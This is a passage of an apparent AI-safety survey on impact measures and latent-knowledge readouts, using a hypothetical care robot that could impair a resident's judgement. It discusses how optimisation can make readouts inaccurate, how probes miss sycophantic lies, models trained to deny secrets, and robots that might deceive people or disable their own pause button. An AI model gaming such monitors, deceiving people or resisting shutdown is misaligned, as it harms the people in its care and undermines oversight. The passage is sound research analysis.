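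This cleverly avoids defining manipulation, but it depends on manipulation being rare unless somebody selects for it, and side effects can be common without anyone selecting for them. If every style of chatter the robot could use would wear residents down, then all the futures look alike and we can't detect the harm by comparing them. Christiano and colleagues describe a similar case, in which breathing slightly different air slowly drives people mad. Most possible atmospheres have this effect, so an average over them would treat madness as the normal result of careful thought. They propose favouring the conditions people are already adapted to. For the nursing home, that would mean something close to AUP's baseline, in which the robot does nothing.

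They also recommend that the person who evaluates a possible future should not be one of the people living in it, so that an AI gains nothing by making its future users easy to please. The resident could evaluate the robot's plans before it carries them out, while her judgement is still intact, and a reporter could answer her questions about what each plan would do to her. That would deal with the problem of an impaired evaluator, but only if the reporter answered honestly.

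### Turning a readout into an auxiliary goal

Suppose designers have a readout, $m(x)$, between 0 and 1. It gives the model's probability that the resident's judgement is intact in a predicted situation $x$. They could add it to AUP as follows:

1. The predictor works out what would follow if the robot contradicted the resident, and what would follow if it stayed silent, for each way the robot might continue.
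2. The reporter reads $m$ from the predictor's internal activity at every step of each predicted future.
3. The designers use that number as an auxiliary reward, $R_m(x)=m(x)$.
4. The agent calculates the most of this reward it could collect after each action, and adds $|Q_m(x,\text{contradict})-Q_m(x,\varnothing)|$ to the penalty for contradicting her.

Suppose the readout is 0.95 while her judgement is intact and 0.15 once it is impaired, the impairment is permanent, and $\gamma=0.9$ as before. If the robot stays silent, it can keep the readout at 0.95 forever, for a discounted total of 9.5. If it contradicts her, it gets 0.95 now and 0.15 at every later step, for a total of $0.95+0.9\times1.5=2.3$. The penalty is the difference, 7.2. Under the original two goals, contradicting her added nothing to the penalty and crossing the room added 1.8.

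This goal also avoids a problem with the indirect signal, which disappeared if the robot could contradict the resident a minute later. With this goal, the best plan after staying silent is to keep leaving her judgement alone, so the penalty remains even if the robot could harm her later.

For the penalty to work, the model has to represent the harm, and the readout has to track that representation when conditions change and stay accurate when the agent optimises against it. Optimisation matters even though an auxiliary goal does not direct the agent's behaviour, because a Q-value is the result of a search for the best plan. To calculate $Q_m$, the agent looks for whatever would raise the readout, including plans that raise it by making it inaccurate.

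Suppose that, after impairing the resident's judgement, the robot could coach her in one step to recite the date and the names of her tablets, and that this would restore the readout to 0.95. The value of contradicting her then rises to $0.95+0.9\times(0.15+0.9\times9.5)=8.78$, and the penalty falls from 7.2 to 0.72, even if the robot never actually coaches her. The penalty would be just as small if the robot could really cure her in one step, so we can't use it to tell whether the robot could cure her or only coach her.

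The readout also needs more than high average accuracy, because the agent chooses its actions partly for their low penalties. If a readout misses 1% of harmful replies, with each miss independent of the others, an agent that compares 100 harmful replies has a 63% chance of finding at least one that the readout scores as harmless. The penalty then steers the agent towards that reply.

### Finding what a model knows but does not output

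Early experiments on ELK used models that researchers had trained to give wrong answers. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) trained eight language models on each of 12 sets of questions, producing 96 "quirky" models. The models answered correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and made systematic errors when it contained the name Bob. On addition questions, for example, they learned to accept a sum in Bob's prompts if its first digit was one too high.

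The researchers trained probes on the models' activations for Alice's prompts only, then applied them to Bob's. They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random true case above a random false one, where guessing scores 0.5. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance. In a harder test, they trained the probe on Alice's easiest questions and applied it to Bob's hardest. It scored 0.79, against a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, recovering about 75% of the gap.

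This is encouraging for the nursing home, because a model that has learned to repeat an impaired resident's opinion of herself might still contain a better one. But the probes needed some correct labels. Mallen and colleagues also tried two methods that need almost none, which would be useful when the labellers are unreliable, but these recovered only 15% and 36% of the gap when trained on all the questions. Probes on the middle layers usually tracked the truth, while those on later layers sometimes tracked whatever the model was about to output.

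The probes may be more practical as an alarm. Mallen and colleagues combined the probe scores from every layer and measured how unusual the combination was compared with those for Alice's easy questions. This separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of about 0.95, without using any examples of untruthful behaviour. Staff could use such an alarm to decide when to stop trusting the robot's answer, but not to find out what had happened to the resident.

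More recent work has tried to extract knowledge that a model denies having. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained one model to answer personal questions as if it knew the user's gender, but to deny knowing it when asked. They trained other models to keep a word secret or follow a coded instruction. A smaller language model, acting as an auditor, then tried to guess each secret.

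The researchers got the best results without looking inside the model. They wrote the opening words of a confession and let the model finish it, or had the model write the user's next message instead of its own. With these methods, the auditor succeeded more than 90% of the time on both gender, where guessing would give 50%, and the coded instruction. Almost no method worked for the secret word when the auditor asked for it directly.

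Reading the models' activations helped less. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a question without retrieving the secret, so the secret is only sometimes present in the activations. Similarly, a care robot planning a tray delivery may not use its information about the resident's memory, and a readout taken then would miss it. The designers would probably need to read the activations while the robot was predicting how the resident would answer a question about last week.

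Reading activations looked far more effective in an earlier draft of the study, because the secret-keeping models had trained on such narrow data that their activations were always biased towards the secret. Mixing in at least ten times as much unrelated chat removed this advantage, which makes the final results more believable. But they still concern a fixed fact that the model learned in training, whereas a resident's judgement can change during a conversation.

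### Reading beliefs about users

*Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to what an impact measure would need. The researchers trained decoders to extract an assistant's beliefs about its user from its activations. One of their concerns was an assistant that infers a user is paranoid and then reinforces her fears. Using the decoders worked better than asking the assistant directly, and the decoders also predicted how its behaviour would change when the researchers edited its internal state.

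Holmov and colleagues, whose probes recovered models' representations of users from ordinary conversations, found two features that would complicate an auxiliary goal. First, the models mostly represented a default person. Their representations of different users were very similar, and the shared part corresponded to an emotionally neutral, middle-income European man who meant no harm. An accurate readout could therefore show a distressed woman as calm, because the model represents users as calm by default.

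The other is that some beliefs were hard to separate. The direction in the model's activations from sceptical to trusting users was almost the same as the one from malicious to benign users (four directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.91, where 1 means identical). If designers rewarded a robot for preserving the resident's scepticism, the readout might also change whenever she seemed friendlier. Changing the inferred intent from malicious to benign reduced one model's refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 62%, so a goal tied to this direction could interfere with other safety behaviour.

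These probes cover only attributes that someone chose in advance. *Activation Oracles* (2025) is more flexible because it trains a copy of a language model to answer plain-English questions about the original model's activations. The paper does this for four models, including Llama-3.3-70B and Claude Haiku 3.5, with about a million training examples. In principle, a designer could ask an oracle whether the user still seems able to remember last week.

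It is hard to tell whether an oracle's answers reflect what the model knows. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle can reconstruct the text around an activation and answer from the text alone. This resembles the human simulator, which answers from the visible evidence and ignores whatever else the model has worked out. Such an oracle would pass any test in which the transcript reveals the answer, but would fail when the resident's messages look normal and the model has other grounds for expecting trouble.

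Oracles can also give vague answers or leave things out. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test of oracles for one model, Qwen3, on safety tasks, in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examines fine-tuned oracles that fail to report particular concepts even when the activations contain them. So an oracle's failure to mention memory loss is only weak evidence that the model has not detected any.

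Training without human answers avoids relying on the impaired labeller. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one module to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. A description scores well if the second module can rebuild the activation accurately from it, whether or not any person agrees with the description. However, the describing module could leave out the resident's memory if mentioning it hardly improved the reconstruction.

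### Readouts under new conditions and under pressure

A readout can fail in new conditions, as when the probes that Holmov and colleagues trained on explicit cues did badly on natural conversations. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found a similar pattern for probes that detect false statements in Llama-3.3-70B. Every probe scored above 0.95 on the kind of statement it was trained on, and probes trained on one of five basic types of truth also did well on the other four. But they failed to detect sycophantic lies, in which the model tells people what they want to hear. A probe trained on another unusual kind of lie scored about 0.28 on the basic types, which is much worse than guessing.

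Missing sycophancy is particularly bad because an assistant that reassures a confused user about her memory may be telling this kind of lie. The failure also seems to come partly from the training that turns a language model into a chatbot, since probes transferred much better between sycophancy and the basic types before this training than after it.

Probes did well on every type when the researchers trained them on all the types together. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.98 for its best probes on politically motivated falsehoods, using a training set of up to 152,980 examples. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes evidence that a new context rotates and rescales the direction a probe relies on, without destroying the information. If so, a better probe could recover it. These results are a reason to train the care robot's readout on many kinds of conversation and impairment,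 though designers cannot collect examples of harms that nobody has recognised yet.

Evidence on readouts under optimisation is scarcer and less reassuring. *The Truth Was Never Gone* cites two earlier studies showing that when rewards train a model to deceive, probes that only observe it can become less accurate. The same might happen if a care robot kept learning while its penalty depended on a readout. Its activations could drift until the readout no longer reflected harm, even without the robot planning to hide it. Designers could retrain the probe regularly, but they would need fresh, trustworthy labels each time. None of these experiments used a readout about a person as part of an impact measure, so it is unknown how quickly one would degrade.

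### Can elicitation recover what the model never represented?

All of this assumes that the model contains the information to be reported. The original care robot's model contains only "chair" and "dock". No reporter could determine from it whether the resident's judgement was impaired, because the activations would be the same either way. Friedl and colleagues avoid this difficulty by assuming that the agent and its developers share the same variables. They acknowledge that it is unclear what would count as an honest answer to a question about something absent from the agent's model.

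The usual reply is that a model needs some account of people's minds to predict them well. Friedl and colleagues cite a proof by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt that agents which respond optimally to every change in their environment must have learned how causes and effects work in it. So a robot that could adapt perfectly to any change in a resident's judgement would have to know how its words affect her. But no real system adapts perfectly, and a robot that only does its job well on ordinary days could know much less.

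A predictor might also model people in terms that have little to do with individual minds. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that makes long-term predictions using unfamiliar principles about how ideas spread, without referring to what any one person believes or wants. It could still predict what individuals say, and someone could in theory translate its principles into facts about them. But the translation might be so complicated that training would produce the human simulator instead.

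The reply is strongest for language models and for harms that affect conversation, because the model then probably contains relevant information that a reporter could extract. It is weakest for a loss that changes almost nothing the resident says, such as the forgotten holiday, because even a perfectly honest reporter would give only the model's best guess, probably that her memory is fine.

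## Scoring effects on people directly

Even with an honest report of what an action would do to a resident's mind, the designers must still decide which changes to penalize. AUP avoids that decision by scoring only the robot's own abilities. The alternative is to score effects on people, which requires at least some information about what matters to them. Researchers disagree about whether an impact measure can be useful without that information.

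### Can a measure ignore what people value?

In *Reversible changes*, Stuart Armstrong (2019) imagined a robot that has to cross a shallow pool with a bucket of water in its way. On the fastest route, the robot kicks the bucket into the pool, where the water has a slightly different balance of salts. The kick is physically the same whatever the water is for, but how hard it is to undo depends on why people value the water. If they care only about having a bucketful, the robot can refill the bucket. If someone balanced the salts for an industrial process, undoing the kick takes a lot of work. If the water comes from the last bath a widow's husband took before he died, nothing can undo it.

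Turner replied that kicking the bucket would change attainable utility for most goals, so an AUP agent would walk round it without any real risk. Armstrong answered that almost any action does irreparable harm according to some utility function, so a robot that avoided all such actions would never act. He argued that the robot sometimes has to kick the bucket, and that only people's preferences determine when.

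Other commenters looked for a way to tell the cases apart without asking what people want. One suggested that AUP would penalise spilling an expensive mixture more than a cheap one, because every goal that needs the mixture loses roughly the cost of replacing it. Another proposed counting a difference as significant if it has large, predictable consequences later, such as the wrong salts making a nuclear reactor explode. Both ideas work for industrial water but not for the widow's bath water, which has no use and no large physical consequences, and a resident's memory of a holiday is more like the bath water.

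More generally, Rohin Shah thought it hard for an impact measure to be objective (independent of human values), safe (able to prevent every catastrophe) and useful (able to let the AI do something worthwhile) all at once. A fixed penalty of 1.01 on every action would meet nearly all the criteria Turner had listed for a good measure, but it would make the agent do nothing. Shah said he had not proved the claim, and Turner warned against giving up on a method after so little work on it.

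Turner had a separate reason to keep human values out of impact measures. These measures are most useful if attempts to teach an AI what people want go wrong, and a measure that relied heavily on the same teaching would fail at the same time. If designers had a measure that reliably captured harm to human values, they would hardly need the rest of the objective, because an agent that minimised that harm would already be aligned.

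Victoria Krakovna agreed with Shah, saying on AXRP that a measure probably can't be both value-agnostic and useful, but that this matters less than people think. Designers could put human preferences into the representation over which they define the measure, into the weights on different options, or both. She was unsure whether this would be easier than teaching an AI human values in general. One advantage might be that people could inspect the low-impact part of the reward separately.

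In her comments on Armstrong's post, she added that an agent might infer some preferences from how people have arranged the world. This could work quite well in a nursing home, where diaries, labelled pill boxes and photographs are good evidence that people care about memory. Armstrong agreed that an impact measure must include some human preferences but not all of them, since people with very different values can agree on what counts as low impact.

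Turner later narrowed the disagreement by separating two purposes of impact measures. He thought designers would not need to describe the world in human terms to stop an AI from seizing power. He thought they eventually would need to do so to prevent side effects in general, because some effects matter only to people and others are too far from the agent to change what it can do. Most of the harms to the resident are of this second kind.

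### Twenty billion questions

The oldest direct approach uses a very long list of facts about the world. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) subtracts a weighted penalty, $R$, from an AI's task utility. The baseline is a world in which the AI was never switched on. To make that world possible, the start signal passes through a wire with a tiny chance of failing. $X$ means that the signal arrives, and $\neg X$ means that it does not.

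The designers choose millions or billions of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange and the brightness of the night at the South Pole. Each possible world $w$ then has a list of values, $V_w$, and one version of the penalty is the largest change in the probability of any complete list:

$$R=\max_w\big|P(V_w\mid X)-P(V_w\mid\neg X)\big|.$$

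The variables do not have to be important or even well defined. Armstrong and Levinstein hoped that an AI could not gain great power without disturbing some of them. They also did not want to penalize the AI for accidents. If its choice of breakfast for a capricious voter happens to decide a very close election, the effect is large, but nobody could have predicted it, so the choice barely changes the probabilities.

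The proposal is a thought experiment and was not tested on an agent. Krakovna said on AXRP that it introduced the comparison with inaction that later measures use.

Suppose the designers add one variable about the resident, whether she passes a weekly recall test. She passes with probability 0.9 without the robot and 0.1 with it. If this is the only variable, $R$ is 0.8. Now add 20 variables that the robot does not affect, each as unpredictable as a coin toss. Every complete list becomes about a million times less likely, and $R$ falls to $0.8/2^{20}$, or less than one in a million. An AI that seized control and fixed all 21 variables would still have an $R$ of almost 1. So this formula is much better at detecting an AI that controls everything than one that harms somebody, and a longer list widens the gap. Armstrong and Levinstein mention that softer versions of the formula could work. For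 example, adding up the change in each variable separately would keep the 0.8.

Another of their definitions is worse at capturing harms to minds. They suggest that a person who lived in nineteenth-century London and left no trace probably had very little impact. The penalty could therefore depend on how much evidence a future observer would need to tell whether the AI had ever run. A resident's lost memory might leave no evidence fifty years later, in which case this definition would count the loss as low impact.

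A third version comes closer to scoring people's interests. It uses a large set of utility functions, chosen to include roughly everything people might care about, and penalises the AI if its existence changes the expected value of any of them. If one of those functions concerns the resident's memory, the loss adds to the penalty. But someone, possibly another AI, has to choose the set, so this version is no longer value-agnostic.

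### What others can still achieve

AUP asks how an action changes the agent's own prospects. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, asked the same question about everyone else. In their setting, the agent finishes its task and then other agents act. When it finishes in state $s'$, it earns

$$\alpha_1\,r_1(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\alpha_2\sum_V P(V)\,V(s').$$

Here $r_1$ is the agent's task reward, and each $V$ is a guess at how much reward someone else will collect from that state onward. $P(V)$ is the probability assigned to that guess. The "caring coefficients" $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ set how much the agent's own reward counts relative to other people's.

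Penalizing every change in what people can achieve, as in AUP, would be a mistake here. Shah pointed out that an AI with such a penalty would never help anyone do anything. Alamdari and colleagues give a version that counts only losses, by replacing $V(s')$ with $\min\big(V(s'),V(s_0)\big)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state. The agent then gains nothing by making people better off than they were at the start.

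They tested the approach in a gridworld where two agents each need the only key to a factory. In one experiment, both agents were active at once and the first also earned a share, $\alpha_2$, of the second's reward:

| Weight on the other agent | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | What the first agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.011 | −24 | −123 | Leaves with the key |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | −25 | −33 | Returns the key on its way out |
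| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | Lets the other use the key first |

Returning the key leaves the first agent 1 worse off and the second 90 better off, so even a very small weight on the second agent's outcome is enough to make the first return it. AUP with goals about the agent's own abilities would give the agent no comparable reason to return a key it no longer needed.

The same method can penalize harm to the resident. Suppose she can expect a reward of 10 from her evening if her judgement is intact and 4 if it is impaired. With $\alpha_2=1$ and $\gamma$ close to 1, contradicting her lowers the robot's reward by about 6, even if her judgement has no effect on the robot's own task. But $V$ is a function of the state, so this works only if the state includes her judgement.

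The loss-only version can also let the robot offset harm to her with benefits. If the impairment lowers her total by 6 and the robot raises it by 6 by bringing her better meals, neither her total nor the robot's score changes. Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might do damage and then just enough good to make up for it. They also leave open where a realistic set of value functions would come from and how to compare one person's rewards with another's.

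#### Adding what people believe

Three of the same researchers extended the method to beliefs in *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023), which replaced $V(s')$ with $V(h,s')$, where $h$ is everything the person has observed. Two situations can be physically identical and still differ in value, because someone who has seen different things will act differently.

They tested this in a simulated kitchen where a robot cooks and a person comes in afterwards. The person cannot see inside closed cupboards. Three robots took part: one with only its task reward, one that took other people into account but assumed they could see everything, and one that used the new formula. With the new formula, the person never lost anything. The other two robots cost the person the following amounts:

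| Situation | Task reward only | Assumes people see everything |
|---|---|---|
| The person wants dishes, which the robot may have moved | 7 | 0 |
| The person wants utensils, which the robot may have moved | 0 | 1 |
| The person wants dishes and will check only one cupboard | Never finds them | 0 |
| The floor is wet and the robot may knock over the warning sign | 10 | 10 |
| An open cupboard reveals food that has expired | 8 | 8 |

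The researchers wrote the person's possible habits by hand, so the results show that the formula works when the robot has a good model of the person, but not that a robot could learn one.

In the last test, the robot shut the cupboard so that the person never learned about the food. If she had seen the food, her belief that it was there would have been true, and it would have led her to eat it. Hiding the food is harmless in a toy kitchen, but the test shows that the score can favour keeping someone ignorant for her own good.

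Klassen and colleagues acknowledge the main limitation, which is that the robot is penalised for a false belief only if the belief lowers the person's expected reward. For example, the lie about a fall keeps the resident off a wet floor. If she would otherwise have risked slipping, the lie raises her expected reward, so the basic formula would reward the robot for telling it and the loss-only version would not penalise it. The lie could count against the robot only through later harms, such as walks she no longer dares to take. They suggest modelling beliefs explicitly so that designers can penalise false ones directly, though they note that people sometimes consider false beliefs acceptable, as when parents tell children about the tooth fairy.

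### Objectives built on human power

Instead of guessing what people want, a designer could protect their ability to get whatever they might want. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, define a person's power in state $s$ as

$$W_h(s)=\log_2\sum_{g}V_h(s,g)^{\zeta}.$$

The sum runs over every goal $g$ the person might have, and $V_h(s,g)$ is the probability that she would achieve it if she tried, given her habits, mistakes and limited information. With $\zeta$ set to 2, the measure favours reliable options. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit of power, while someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, has 0 bits.

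Suppose the resident might want to spend the afternoon in her room, the lounge, the garden or the chapel. With her judgement intact, she gets to whichever she chooses 90% of the time, so her power is $\log_2(4\times0.81)\approx1.7$ bits. If impaired judgement reduces each chance to 50%, her power falls to $\log_2(4\times0.25)=0$. The measure therefore falls when her judgement is impaired, whether or not the robot gains anything, provided the robot's model of her includes the impairment.

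To combine several people, Heitzig and Potham write $X_h=2^{W_h}$ and reward the robot with

$$-\Big(\sum_h X_h^{-\xi}\Big)^{\eta}.$$

With $\xi=1$, the terms for the resident and an equally powerful nurse add up to about $0.31+0.31=0.62$, and a smaller sum is better. Impairing the resident raises her term to 1, which puts the sum above 1 however much power the nurse gains, so helping the nurse could not justify harming the resident.

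In a small gridworld, a robot trained on this objective learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and move out of the person's way in all five training runs, without knowing where she wanted to go. However, the test involved only one simulated person, whose judgement the robot could not affect. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) derive revised formulas from explicit axioms. The revision is mostly theoretical, and they leave large-scale tests to a companion paper.

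Some of the incentives that Heitzig and Potham found in 2025 involve people's minds. The robot might give people inaccurate beliefs about one another if accurate ones would lead to a bad outcome for everyone, because this would increase people's power. Heitzig and Potham suggest an extra penalty for the gap between what people expect others to do and what others will do. The robot might also disable its own pause button if it considers itself very helpful. A convenient error in its model of human judgement could make it believe it is empowering people when it is not.

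The measure also does not account for what a person wants. Turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist leaves him just as able to watch the videos or avoid them, so his power does not change. The measure misses the forgotten holiday too, unless the resident might have a goal that depends on remembering it.

#### Helping one person at another's expense

Designers also have to decide whose power counts. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) puts a user, a bystander and an AI assistant in five-by-five gridworlds full of boxes. It measures each person's *empowerment*, which is how much information her next three actions carry about the resulting state. The assistant counts as disempowering the bystander if her empowerment is lower than it would be with an assistant that acts at random.

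They trained some assistants to maximise the user's empowerment and others to infer and serve the user's goal. The table gives the share of 100 random layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment:

| What the assistant can do | Maximises user's empowerment | Serves user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
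| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

An assistant serving the user's inferred goal often froze the bystander when she moved near the user. Yang and colleagues think it treated her movements as noise. An assistant maximising empowerment had less reason to freeze her, because it already assumed she would move at random.

These numbers depend on the baseline. In one layout, the bystander started out trapped in a corner and the assistant left the box where it was. This counts as disempowerment because the baseline is an assistant that acts at random, which would sometimes have freed her. It would not count if the baseline were an assistant that does nothing, as in AUP.

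In 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, an assistant whose objective included her empowerment raised it in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user earned significantly less reward. A robot working for a nurse would face the same trade-off if keeping a resident confused made the nurse's rounds easier. Its designers could not protect the resident just by maximising the nurse's empowerment.

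### Penalising changes in preferences

Power measures miss Bob's conversion because they do not track preferences. Micah Carroll, Anca Dragan and colleagues targeted such changes in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). Their procedure has three steps:

1. Train a model on records of past users to predict how people's preferences would change under a new recommender.
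2. Choose a set of "safe" changes, such as the way preferences would drift if the system did not interfere.
3. Train the recommender to earn engagement while staying close to the safe changes.

In outline, the objective is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \text{engagement}_t\Big]-\nu\,D\big(u^{\pi},u^{\text{safe}}\big),$$

where $u^{\pi}$ is the predicted course of the user's preferences under recommender $\pi$, $D$ is a measure of distance and $\nu$ is the penalty weight. In simulations, recommenders trained for long-term engagement had an incentive to shift users' preferences, and the penalty let them avoid manipulative behaviour while still keeping users engaged.

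This is the closest of the four designs to an impact measure on a person's mind. It covers only preferences, though, so a recommender that shortened people's attention spans or gave them false beliefs would incur a penalty only if their preferences also changed. It also has to infer preferences from behaviour. In a simulation, researchers can check these inferences against the preferences they gave the simulated users, but a company with real users has only clicks and similar evidence.

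#### Removing the reason to influence people

A variant removes the benefit to the agent of influencing someone, instead of adding a penalty. Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt proposed it in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022). Designers mark part of the world, such as a user's preferences, as "delicate". The agent then earns credit only for effects on its reward that do not pass through the delicate part. One way to calculate this credit is to predict an action's results while holding the delicate part to the course it would have taken under a baseline policy.

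In the tray example, the resident lets the robot clear her tray with probability 0.6 if it stays silent and 1.0 if it impairs her judgement by contradicting her. If designers mark her judgement as delicate, the robot evaluates contradicting her as if she could still object, so it expects a probability of 0.6 either way and gains nothing by harming her. The designers do not have to decide how bad the harm is or choose a penalty weight. If they mark her beliefs as delicate too, the robot gets no credit for persuading her with an honest explanation, though it is not penalised for giving one.

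The drawback is that the robot has no reason to avoid harming her either. It might announce every turn so that nobody trips, and the noise might wear down her confidence. Because the benefit of the announcements does not depend on her confidence, the robot gets full credit for them and no penalty for the damage. Path-specific objectives therefore address manipulation more than side effects. They also need a model that represents her judgement as a separate variable. A robot that has learned only that people object less after being contradicted has no such variable to hold fixed.

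### What she believes she can do

Any method that scores a person's prospects has to specify which prospects it scores. She has a belief about what she can achieve, which may be wrong. She also has a real chance of success, given how she will act on her beliefs, and a chance she would have if she made the best possible choices. Heitzig and Potham's formulas separate the first two, using her own estimate to predict her behaviour and the robot's estimate to calculate her power.

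Suppose the resident hopes to walk to the garden and back this afternoon:

| What the robot does | Chance she believes she has | Real chance | Chance with the best choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| Impairs her judgement without her noticing | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Tells her falsely that she fell yesterday | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.95 |
| Makes her forget a holiday | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.95 |

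A score that assumes she makes the best possible choices misses all of the harms, because it leaves out the damage to her judgement. A score based on her beliefs detects the lie but not the impairment. A score based on her real chance of success detects both, but it detects the lie only because the lie discourages her from trying. None of these scores detects that she has forgotten the holiday.

Belief-based scores also give an agent a reason to deceive. John Wentworth raised this problem in an exchange with Turner (TurnTrout), using the example of a man who wants ghosts to be happy, and Turner added the example of a driver whose attention an AI diverts from a cliff. In the garden example, suppose the path is icy and the resident is about to notice. If she notices, she will take a longer route and believe her chance is 0.6, when it is really 0.8. If the robot distracts her, she will still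 believe her chance is 0.9, when it is really 0.5. Distracting her therefore counts as a gain of 0.3 under a belief-based score, but a loss of 0.3 under a score based on her real chance.

The real chance is clearly the better choice here, but it is harder to obtain because the robot cannot learn it by asking her. The robot has to predict for itself what she will do and what will follow, so much of the score would have to come from a readout of what the model represents about her. AUP avoids the choice by guarding only against the AI taking power from people, so it does not try to detect most of the harms in the table.

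### Whose preferences count

Using real chances does not settle which preferences the score should use when an action changes people's preferences. Alamdari and colleagues fix their value functions in advance, which amounts to using the preferences people had before the action. Researchers who built on their work suggest learning the functions from people's behaviour. A robot that kept learning them while it worked would have a reason to make people easier to please, because contented behaviour would raise its estimate of how well people were doing.

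Natural drift, as used in the recommender simulations, is a compromise between earlier and later preferences. It allows people to change, but it treats whatever would have happened without the system as safe. Suppose Bob were drifting towards conspiracy theories on his own. A recommender that fed him more of them at the same pace would stay close to the safe course, while one that helped him reconsider would incur a penalty.

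None of the rules that Carroll and colleagues compared in 2024 was both safe and practical, so designers still have to judge which kinds of influence are legitimate.

How much that matters depends on the harm. Armstrong observes that people with different values can agree on what counts as low impact. This is plausible for severe memory loss and impaired judgement, so a measure could penalise these harms using fairly little information about what people want. It is much less plausible for changes in preferences, because the people who would have to agree include Bob both before and after the change.
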